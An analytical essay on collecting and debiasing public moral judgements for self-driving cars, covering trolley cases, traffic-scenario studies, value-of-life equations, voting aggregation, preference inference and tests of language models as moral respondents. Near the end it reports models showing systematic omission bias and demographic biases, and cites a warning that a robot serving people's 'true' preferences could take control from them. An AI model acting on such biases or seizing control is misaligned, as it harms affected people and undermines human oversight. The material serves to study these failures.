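Discussing a case can bring up facts and objections that someone answering alone would miss. A cyclist might explain that she swerves to avoid drains, and a lorry driver might explain what he can't see in his mirrors. Discussion also comes closer than a private questionnaire to meeting Rawls's requirement that everyone concerned be heard.

The obvious danger is that people follow the group for no good reason. In experiments by Pucci and Gagliardi, participants decided whether a self-driving car should swerve into a wall, at some risk to its driver, or carry on towards five pedestrians. People were more likely to choose the wall when they believed that other drivers had done so, even though they had heard no argument for it. The same could happen in a group discussion, especially if the most confident person speaks first.

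A group can reduce pressure to conform by having its members write down an answer and a reason before anyone speaks. A facilitator then reads out the reasons without names, the group discusses them, and everyone votes in secret. If many people change their minds after hearing a reason that nobody can answer, that is better evidence than if they do so after seeing how many people hold each view.

Even a good discussion makes answers less independent, which weakens the argument from Condorcet's theorem. Statisticians estimate the loss of precision with the factor 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between its members' answers. With groups of six and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2, so 600 people give about as precise an estimate as 300 who answered independently. A researcher who treated the 600 answers as independent would overstate her certainty.

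### Are trolley cases the wrong material?

Careful collection doesn't help if the survey asks about the wrong cases. In 1951, Rawls excluded hypothetical cases and preferred conflicts likely to arise in ordinary life. Those criteria rule out nearly every question in the Moral Machine. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019), Keeling defends such cases against four objections.

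Himmelreich doubts that trolley cases will happen. A car moving slowly enough to choose between victims will rarely need to, and one moving too fast to avoid a crash probably lacks the control to choose. Keeling grants this for the sake of argument and compares trolley cases to ideal gases, which don't exist either. The ideal gas law still helps us understand real gases, because it isolates how pressure, volume and temperature depend on each other. A trolley case can likewise isolate one morally relevant property.

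Keeling's example is a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could brake, and the motorcyclist would hit and kill the pedestrians, or it could accelerate into him, killing him but saving them. If only harm mattered, the car would have to hit him. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake, and concludes that the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters too. This result is useful even if the situation never occurs on a real road.

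Critics also point out that trolley cases have certain outcomes, whereas real driving involves risk. Keeling replies that an expected-utility calculation needs both moral values and probabilities, and that trolley cases help with the values while the probabilities come from elsewhere. This assumes that a value found in a case of certain death still applies when the risk is one in a million. Someone may refuse to kill a bystander to save two people and yet accept a tiny risk to him for a small gain in everyone else's safety. Researchers therefore need to test how much people's judgements change when outcomes are risky rather than certain. The experiments with the wall began to do this by varying the chance of injury. People became more willing to swerve as the risk to the driver fell or the risk to the pedestrians rose.

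The remaining objections concern engineering and politics. Cars increasingly learn from examples, so they may not be able to use a list of verdicts on trolley cases. Keeling concedes that this rules out algorithms that take such cases as inputs and return the permitted actions. He wants to use the cases to find principles that engineers and philosophers can apply when they design the car. Himmelreich's political objection is that society needs a compromise between people's values, which moral arguments about cases can't provide. Keeling agrees that the public must be able to accept the result but denies that acceptance is enough, since a majority can agree on something immoral.

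The defence works for a philosopher who uses a few cases to refute a principle such as "only harm matters", but it doesn't justify a developer turning millions of trolley answers into weights, because knowing that a factor matters isn't enough to know how much it matters on an ordinary road. Conway and Kahane have a similar disagreement in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*. Conway thinks such dilemmas can reveal the processes behind moral judgement, though not whether ordinary people are utilitarians. Kahane replies that the dilemmas we care about go far beyond trolleys.

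### Drivers, deeds and consequences

In *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023) argued that researchers should replace trolley dilemmas with ordinary traffic scenarios. Their scenarios vary the driver's character and intentions (agent), whether the driver obeys the rules (deed), and how the trip ends (consequence). At that stage the team had only done pilot testing, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. It planned to collect data from thousands of people and use the data to create algorithms for cars.

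*Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) was the first test in traffic. In the study, 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy each judged two short written stories. In one, a parent driving a child to school meets a yellow light. Versions of the story varied whether the parent was caring or abusive, whether the parent stopped or sped up, and whether the child arrived on time or missed school because of a minor crash. All three factors affected the ratings in the expected direction, and it made no difference which moral theory a philosopher preferred.

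Cecchini and colleagues (2026) showed the stories in different formats. They analysed responses from 457 professional ethicists, about half of whom read the text while the rest watched computer-generated clips. They also had 146 students sit in a room with a 360-degree screen and judge 15 clips each, three from each of five scenarios. The scenarios included a cow on the road and an ambulance on a narrow mountain road. Everyone rated the driver's conduct from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). The table shows how many points each factor added to the rating when it was good instead of bad. The students' figures are for what they personally found acceptable.

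| | Ethicists, text | Ethicists, video | Students, 360-degree video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.1 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| Obeying the rule | −1.4 | +1.7 | +0.9 |
| No collision | +2.0 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

The ethicists who read the stories rated breaking the rule as more acceptable than obeying it. Averaged over both formats, the effect of obeying the rule was close to zero, so a developer who saw only the average would conclude that ethicists don't care about traffic rules. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that readers may have considered the violations minor, or may have imagined circumstances that excused them, but admit that they have no compelling explanation. The written format alone can't explain the result, because the philosophers in the 2025 study read nearly the same stories and favoured obeying the rules.

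They find it encouraging that more realistic formats gave results closer to their model. But fitting a model doesn't make a judgement better. The study with students also used different people, more scenes and repeated ratings, and any of these could have improved the fit.

The strong effect of character is a bigger problem for training a car. The bad drivers in these stories abuse a child or mistreat a stray dog. A man's cruelty to dogs has no bearing on whether he should stop at a stop sign, so if it lowers the rating of his driving, the rating is systematically distorted. Intentions can be relevant, as when a driver is rushing an injured passenger to hospital. Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge that they chose strong cues, and propose that a car could show something like good character by braking gently or being courteous at junctions. That seems sensible, but their respondents judged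 only human drivers.

The most useful finding is that ethicists who held different moral theories judged these ordinary cases similarly. If this is right, surveys about everyday driving will produce fewer contested preferences than surveys about whom to kill. The evidence is only moderately strong, because answers to the questionnaire that sorted people by theory fitted its intended structure poorly. Students it classed as favouring duties even rated rule-breaking slightly higher than rule-keeping.

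### A protocol for passing a cyclist

These studies measure how acceptable people find a driver's conduct, but a planner needs a way to weigh one risk against another. In the overtaking example, a million close passes lead to 5 collisions with the cyclist and 1 head-on collision, while moving over leads to 2 collisions with the cyclist and 3 head-on collisions. The choice depends on *w*, the weight of a head-on collision relative to striking the cyclist, which a survey could estimate as follows.

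The briefing gives the risks as collisions per million passes, describes the usual injuries, and includes short statements from a cyclist, an oncoming driver and a passenger. A silent clip shows both passes from the bicycle and from the car, without a crash. This guards against respondents judging in ignorance or from figures that mean nothing to them. The briefing may introduce its writer's bias, so cyclists' and motorists' organisations should both check the text. Half the respondents should read the statements in the opposite order, because order affected the philosophers' judgements.

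Participants then answer a few questions to check that they have understood, such as which pass leads to fewer collisions in total. Anyone who gets one wrong sees the explanation again and has another try. Excluding these people would be quicker, but it could remove people with less schooling and make the sample less representative of the public.

Respondents next answer alone, anonymously and with no time limit. They can choose either way of passing the cyclist, say they have no preference, or have the car wait behind the cyclist. Leaving out the last option would create an artificial dilemma, much as the Moral Machine did by omitting equal treatment. Including it lets people avoid the hard question, so those who choose it also say what the car should do if it has to pass. Recording answers before any discussion keeps the group from influencing them, but it may also make people defend what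 they wrote.

The survey varies the number of added collisions to find how much weight respondents give a head-on collision relative to striking the cyclist. Moving over always spares the cyclist 3 collisions in a million, but adds 1, 2, 3 or 4 head-on collisions, in random order. A respondent who moves over when it adds 2 but not when it adds 3 treats a head-on collision as between 1 and 1.5 times as bad as striking the cyclist. Few people could give a weight if asked directly, so the survey infers it from their choices. But varying the numbers may teach respondents that the numbers are what matters, as Bergmann's repeated trials may have done.

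After that, respondents consider the case from each position and then from behind a veil of ignorance, with an equal chance of being the cyclist, the oncoming driver or the car's passenger. This should reduce favouritism towards whichever road user they usually are. If all three would be hurt equally in a collision, passing close gives a total of 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 units of risk and moving over gives 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, so a self-interested person behind the veil would want the car to pass close. If people inside cars would be hurt half as badly, the totals are 6 and 5, and she would want it to move over. The veil leaves out that the cyclist endangers nobody else, which some people think entitles her to extra protection. Researchers should therefore keep the answers from before and after this exercise, and ask anyone who changed her mind why.

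Respondents then discuss the written reasons in groups of six, each including regular cyclists and regular drivers, and vote in secret. Discussion can bring up a consideration that most people overlooked, but it can also spread one person's mistake to the other five. Some respondents should skip this step so that researchers can see what it changed.

A survey can test whether moral judgements are stable by asking everyone again three weeks later, with the options in a different order and the risks described as the chance of passing safely instead of the chance of a collision. If each person has a settled view but picks the wrong option 5% of the time, about 90% of the answers will match. If only 75% match, people may be picking the wrong option about 15% of the time, the wording may have changed their answers, or they may never have had a settled view. Some people may remember their first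 answer and repeat it to seem consistent, and those who found the survey tedious may not come back. Stable answers can also be biased, since a respondent who thinks that bicycles don't belong on the road may give the same answer both times.

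## Can bias be removed after the judgements are collected?

A respondent who gives the same prejudiced answer twice passes every check in that protocol. Most existing answers come from surveys with far fewer checks. Developers can't question the people who took those surveys again, but they can change the model they fit to the answers.

### The equation

The value-of-life model adds up everything that favours one side of a dilemma and turns the total into a probability. In their 2017 experiment, Sütfeld and colleagues used a version with a term for the car's starting lane. With another term for haste, the model becomes

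P(spare A) = 1 / (1 + e^−X), where

X = β₁(a₁ − b₁) + β₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + λs + τtp.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P(spare A) | the probability that a respondent spares side A rather than side B |
| e | a mathematical constant, about 2.718 |
| a₁, b₁ | how much of the first feature (such as the number of people) sides A and B have |
| β₁ | the weight of that feature; β₂ is the weight of the second feature, and so on |
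| s | 1 if side A survives when the car stays in its lane, −1 if side B does |
| λ | the strength of the preference for staying in lane |
| t | 1 if the respondent had to hurry, 0 if not |
| p | 1 if A are pedestrians and B passengers, −1 if it is the other way round, 0 otherwise |
| τ | how strongly haste favours pedestrians, as it did in Frank's experiments |

Suppose a car carrying one executive is heading for two homeless people on a crossing, and can avoid them only by swerving into a wall. The two pedestrians are side A. This example uses invented weights of 0.8 for each extra person, 1.2 for high status, 0.5 for staying in lane and 0.4 for haste.

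| Term | As collected | Lane and haste terms set to zero | Status weight deleted as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people: 0.8 × (2 − 1) | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| High status: 1.2 × (0 − 1) | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Staying in lane: 0.5 × (−1) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Haste: 0.4 × 1 × 1 | +0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| X | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| P(spare the two pedestrians) | 38% | 40% | 69% |

Setting the lane and haste terms to zero hardly changes the result, because their effects nearly cancel out. A car that follows the more probable answer would still kill two homeless people to save an executive, unless the status weight is deleted.

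The arithmetic is easy, but each step relies on an assumption. Setting *t* to zero predicts the answer of someone in the survey's slowest group, which had four seconds in the 2017 experiment, not what people would say after a week. Setting λ to zero removes moral conviction along with mere reluctance to act.

Haste may also need a different term. The one-second limit in that experiment roughly halved the range of the weights instead of favouring one side, so multiplying the weights by a half would represent its effect better than adding τ. Halving all the feature weights doesn't change which side they favour, so if the lane term were removed, a car that always chose the higher-scoring side would behave the same with or without a correction for haste.

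The lane weight in the slow trials was 0.47, so about 62% of drivers would stay in lane if the two obstacles had equal value. (Sütfeld and colleagues print it as −0.47, which in their formula would mean a preference for changing lanes, but they describe it as reluctance.) Sütfeld and colleagues could estimate this weight because they balanced the starting lane and the position of the obstacles across participants. In Tolmeijer's pictures, the car was always heading for the pedestrians. If 62% of respondents spare the pedestrians in such a survey, the weight for being a pedestrian exceeds the lane weight by 0.49, but the two weights might be 0.49 and 0, or 0.99 and 0.5. A developer who wants to remove only the lane weight therefore can't tell how much to subtract.

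### Stand-in features

Deleting a weight removes only that feature's influence when the survey varied the features independently. If the software assigns age and status at random, executives are no older on average than homeless people, so the weight for age includes none of the effect of status. The developer can set the status weight to zero or refit the model without status. The results will be nearly the same, although refitting shrinks the other weights slightly because choices that depended on status now look like noise.

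Recorded driving is different, because features on real roads are correlated. Suppose, with invented figures, that drivers leave most cyclists 150 centimetres of room but leave delivery riders only 130, because they look down on delivery riders. Drivers don't respond to the box on a cyclist's back itself, but 80% of cyclists with a box are delivery riders, compared with 5% of those without one.

A developer who disapproves of the prejudice deletes the riders' occupation from the data and fits the model again. Cyclists with a box got 134 centimetres on average and cyclists without one got 149, so the model learns to leave 15 centimetres less for a box. In general,

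new weight of the stand-in = its own weight + deleted weight × difference in frequency,

which here is 0 + (−20) × (0.80 − 0.05) = −15. Three quarters of the prejudice is still there, and it now also affects a student who carries her cello in a box. In a randomised survey the difference in frequency would be zero, and so would the weight of the box.

A developer can avoid this by keeping occupation in the data while fitting the model and deleting its weight afterwards. The box then gets its own weight, which is zero. The developer may therefore have to record the characteristic she wants the car to ignore. A camera doesn't record people's jobs, so someone would have to guess them from the pictures. Removing the bias is harder still with a neural network that goes from video to steering, because no single weight stands for occupation. The developer can at least edit the box out of a clip and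 see whether the car's path changes.

### Leaving a feature out of the questions

The simplest way to stop a model from learning from a characteristic is never to ask about it. Rachel Freedman and her colleagues did this with race in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. They described each patient by age (30 or 70), drinking (one alcoholic drink a month or five a day) and general health (otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission). This makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs, and every participant judged all 28.

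Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to calculate a score *p* for each kind of patient from the answers. In this model, the probability of choosing patient *i* over patient *j* is *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). This is another form of the value-of-life model, with the logarithms of the scores as the weights. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, the 30-year-old with cancer who rarely drank scored 0.24, and the 70-year-old with both problems scored 0.003.

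They warn that a score four times as high does not make a patient four times as important to save. The same is true of value-of-life weights, which measure how consistently people choose one side rather than how much they think is at stake. If everyone very slightly preferred saving a cat to saving a rabbit, nearly all the answers would favour the cat and its weight would be enormous. A planner that used such weights to trade one risk against another would be treating how consistently people agree as a measure of how much each outcome matters.

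Partly for this reason, the kidney program uses the scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the scores to choose between the ways of reaching it. In simulations it matched about 62% of patients, as many as the ordinary program did, but it matched the highest-scoring kind of patient nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring kind. The patients who gained or lost were mostly those who were hard to match because of their own or their donors' blood types. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, the results hardly changed.

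Tie-breaking is harder to apply in traffic because two paths almost never have exactly the same risk, whereas two sets of transplants often save exactly the same number of people. If one path has 3.30 units of risk and another has 3.31, the program won't use the scores unless somebody has decided that a gap of 0.01 counts as a tie.

Race may still influence people's judgements when a survey leaves it out. Freedman and colleagues admit that subtler forms of bias may remain. For example, a participant who reads that someone has five drinks a day may picture a poor man and judge him for his poverty, and that judgement would affect the score for drinking. Kim and colleagues object that a survey which leaves out race is neither an accurate record of a culture nor a moral assessment of it. The inaccuracy matters little for a car, since hardly anyone wants it to reproduce racism. The lack of a moral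 assessment is a serious problem, because omitting one feature doesn't show that the remaining ones deserve their weights.

### Rules that override the weights

Sütfeld and colleagues would let higher-level rules override the fitted weights, but they don't think rules are enough on their own. Real situations vary by degree, so a list of categories will miss combinations, draw arbitrary boundaries or grow too long for anyone to understand. Differences of degree are easier to represent in the equation. If the cameras give a 70% probability that a figure is a person and not a signpost, the program can enter 0.7 instead of 1.

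A rule such as "people before animals" doesn't remove the need for moral weights. In their 2017 article, Sütfeld and colleagues ask what a car should do if it must either almost certainly kill a dog or take a 5% risk of injuring a person. Under the rule, the car should kill the dog, and many people would agree. But the car should also kill the dog if the risk to the person is one in a billion. To avoid this, someone has to set a threshold, which means deciding how much risk to a person is acceptable to save a dog.

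Rules are also better at prohibiting actions than reasons. Software can check whether a path crosses a sidewalk, but it can't tell from the path whether somebody's status affected the choice. To find out, a developer has to rerun the scene with the executive and the homeless person swapped. If the car's choice changes, status made the difference. The test will miss the effect of a feature that stands in for status unless the developer swaps that feature too.

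Where the rules permit several paths, the learned weights still determine which one the car takes. Kim and colleagues make this point against a proposal to use ethical rules as constraints on what a machine learns from observation. They argue that the is-ought objection still applies to any norms the machine learns within those constraints. They also describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It learned good manners because its designers had picked well-behaved pedestrians, and it might have learned to jostle if it had watched a crowded New York street. Choosing the examples can therefore guide behaviour as a rule would, but it requires the same moral judgement as choosing the rule.

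### Combining individual models by vote

Another method leaves each person's preferences unchanged and relies on other people to outvote the unusual ones. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system from the choices of 1.3 million Moral Machine users. They fitted a model to each person's choices and combined the models into a single model of society's preferences. The system scores every option in a dilemma and selects the one with the best score. Kim and colleagues note that its designers claimed only that it makes "credible" decisions, not ethical ones.

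Voting is good at removing random error and eccentric views, but it keeps any prejudice that most voters share. It may also be unfair to minorities. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines how Noothigattu and colleagues combined the models by averaging people's weights. Suppose 70 people give a factor a weight of +1 and 30 give it −1. The average is +0.4, so the majority gets its way in every case that depends on this factor. Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If people could report their own weights and the 30 reported −3, the average would fall to −0.2 and the minority would win all of those cases.

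*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests voting rules that share out decisions over time. If opinion splits 70–30, a proportional rule would give the minority its preferred outcome in about three cases in ten. The researchers fitted one model to each country's Moral Machine answers and simulated 100 rounds of voting between countries. In earlier work, country models had predicted answers more accurately than models of individuals, perhaps because people in a country share a culture, and perhaps also because a model of one person has to rely on the 13 scenes of a normal session.

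Proportionality is attractive when people disagree about questions such as how to balance passengers against pedestrians, but it is the wrong way to handle prejudice. If 30% of voters would sacrifice a homeless person to save an executive, averaging lets the other 70% overrule them, while a proportional rule makes the car act on their prejudice in three out of ten such crashes. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the voting approach to other fields, including kidney exchanges and help for judges. In all of them, someone has to decide which preferences should count before a voting rule can be fair.

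### Can behaviour show which part is the mistake?

Every correction so far assumes that the developer already knows which part of an answer is the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that software can't work this out from behaviour alone.

They describe a person by two things: what she values (her reward function) and how she gets from her values to her actions (her planner). The planner contains all her skill and all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour and has to work back to both. Take a driver who always passes cyclists too closely:

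- She wants cyclists to be safe, and always does the opposite of what she wants.
- She wants cyclists to be in danger, and always does what she wants.

Both lines predict the same behaviour on every road, so video cannot show which is true. More generally, for any behaviour and any set of values, some planner connects the two, even if that planner simply makes the person act that way whatever she values. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more recordings would not help.

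Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest theory that fits, does not rule out the absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Turning the first line into the second requires only two minus signs, so the programs are about equally long. Some absurd theories are among the shortest of all, such as the theory that the driver values nothing and simply behaves as she does. A sensible theory has to be longer because it must describe each bias in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, digits from people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's errors would need thousands of such facts.

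This last step is weaker than the rest because Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture supported by examples, and their measure of length depends on a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely. But the two minus signs are enough to cause the problem without this step.

The value-of-life equation has the same gap. If we multiply X by a number *r* for how well people's choices serve their values, the data determine only the products *r*β. A weight of 0.8 with *r* = 1 and a weight of −0.8 with *r* = −1 fit the answers equally well. The usual model implicitly sets *r* to 1. This assumes noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better options more often than worse ones and make only random mistakes. The assumption rules out a driver who does the opposite of what she wants, but it also treats every consistent mistake as a value. A driver who passes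 too close to cyclists because she always misjudges distances looks like one who doesn't care about them.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the software needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation can't supply them. Several such assumptions could separate values from errors in judgements about traffic. A developer could assume that certain influences, such as a time limit or an imagined role, are never part of what people value. If an experiment assigns these influences at random, she can measure their effect and subtract it. She could also assume that the corrections people make to their own answers when calm reveal what they value.

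Or she could study people's errors in a task where their aim is known. Suppose drivers who are told to pass a traffic cone at 150 centimetres pass it at 120 on average. Then a driver who leaves a cyclist 120 centimetres is probably aiming for 150. This works only if people misjudge cyclists in the same way as cones, which is also an assumption, but a fairly modest one.

The most direct reply came from research on learning how people plan. In their published paper, Armstrong and Mindermann mention work submitted to a 2019 conference that starts by assuming people are roughly rational, then adapts its model of their planning to fit systematic errors. They call it a promising first try. It works around the result but doesn't refute it, since it still starts from an assumption about rationality.

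Another objection is that people judge each other's motives and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must therefore share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. This seems right, and it makes the result less alarming for cars, because shared assumptions already rule out absurd conclusions, such as that most drivers want to hit cyclists. The difficulty remains where people don't share the assumption. In Frank's experiments, for example, hurried people spared pedestrians more often. The answers are consistent with haste having distorted their judgement, but also with the extra time having let the others talk themselves out of a sound rule.

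Looking inside the decision-maker might help. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. She stays in even though Bob is acting as if his hand were stronger. She may want his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his confidence means he will win. If Alice were a program, her code would show which estimate she used, as long as the names in the code were accurate, but human brains have no such labels.

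They also warn that a robot that assumes people are irrational and serves their true preferences would have a reason to take control away from anyone who pursues those preferences badly. Similarly, a developer who attributes more errors to the public may build a car that ignores more of the public's answers.

### Language models as respondents

A developer who needs a million judgements might ask a language model instead of people. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on Moral Machine dilemmas. Like human visitors to the Moral Machine website, the models broadly favoured people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from humans in some of their preferences. The models' preferences also tended to be more uncompromising than people's.

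This matters if their answers replace human ones in the equation. Suppose 60% of people would spare the larger of two groups, but a model does so 95% of the time. The fitted weight on group size would rise about sevenfold, from 0.41 to 2.94, although the model and the majority agree on whom to spare. A car weighing group size against some other factor would then almost always decide by group size.

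*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found different moral biases in every model it tested. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models on dilemmas involving characteristics that discrimination law typically protects, and found significant biases in all nine. Openly published models had stronger preferences for marginalised groups. A developer who replaced human answers with a model's to remove a prejudice against homeless people might therefore introduce a preference for them, and the car would still weigh people by status.

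It is doubtful how much such tests measure moral preferences. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the order and labelling of the options had confounded earlier results. Changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter the answers, and they concluded that the earlier findings do not hold. The problem partly remains in later work. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes giving ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet exactly the questions that people had answered, while acknowledging that order and labels may influence a model. When a model declined to answer on the grounds that it had no moral preferences, the researchers told it to choose one of the options, much as the Moral Machine made people choose even if they objected to ranking lives.

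### Models that prefer to do nothing

The best-documented bias is a preference for inaction, or omission bias. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) first tested several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas, and the models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did. A second study in the paper, with 490 people, repeated this result. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when rewording the question made "no" stand for a different action. The human answers did not show this tendency. Maier told PsyPost (*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*) that people should not rely uncritically on advice from these models.

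*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test of 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to have him do it. In the second, he is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop him. A model that consistently chooses to end the deer's suffering will answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. A model that answers "no" to both leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second, so its answers have only inaction in common.

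Eight models answered "no" to both versions of 30% of the dilemmas on average. The rate ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the smaller of two Gemma models. Five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, had rates between 6% and 25%. In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate.

These figures overstate how often the bias would appear in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which simulated followers of different moral theories disagreed. In a random sample of all their valid dilemmas, the average rate for the eight models was about 17%. Their test also can't separate a preference for inaction from a habit of saying "no", because inaction is always the "no" answer. GPT-4o was the only model without that habit in the study by Cheung and colleagues, and on this test it had the lowest rate of all 13 models,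 at 6.0%. This suggests that some of what the test counts as omission bias is a tendency to say "no".

Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by changing the instructions. The table gives averages for the eight models.

| Instruction | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step first | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
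| State a moral principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Thinking step by step halved the inaction rate but more than doubled the rate of the opposite fault, so the total share of inconsistent answers fell only from 36% to 28%. Asking for a tentative answer first made the results worse, perhaps because the model then produced reasons to support it. Stating a principle first helped most models but raised the inaction rate of the smaller Llama model from 49% to 90%.

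### What this means for labels and for driving

Suppose a model labels 1,000 clips in which a car could move over for a cyclist. In 300 of them it picks whichever option requires no action, and in the other 700 it picks moving over half the time. If it is asked whether the car should move over, it labels 350 clips "move over". If it is told the car is about to move over and asked whether to stop it, it labels 650 that way. The wording of the question would then determine which manoeuvre the car learned to favour, and collecting more labels from the same model would repeat the error.

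However, bias is easier to correct in a model than in a group of people. A developer can show a model both versions of the same scene as often as she likes, changing one detail at a time, whereas people get bored and remember their last answer. She can then estimate the effect of the wording and set it to zero, like λ in the equation. Discarding the inconsistent answers would be a mistake. Inaction was most common where the simulated moral theories disagreed most, so she would be removing the hard cases from the car's training data.

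The implications for a model that helps to drive are less clear. Nobody in these studies gave a model control of a vehicle, and the instructions for writing the paired dilemmas warn against using one kind of pair for split-second acts such as swerving. A moving car also has no exact equivalent of the deer. A model that answers "no" both to starting to overtake and to abandoning the manoeuvre halfway may be showing omission bias, but it may also be right both times, because braking beside a cyclist with traffic approaching carries different risks from never having pulled out.
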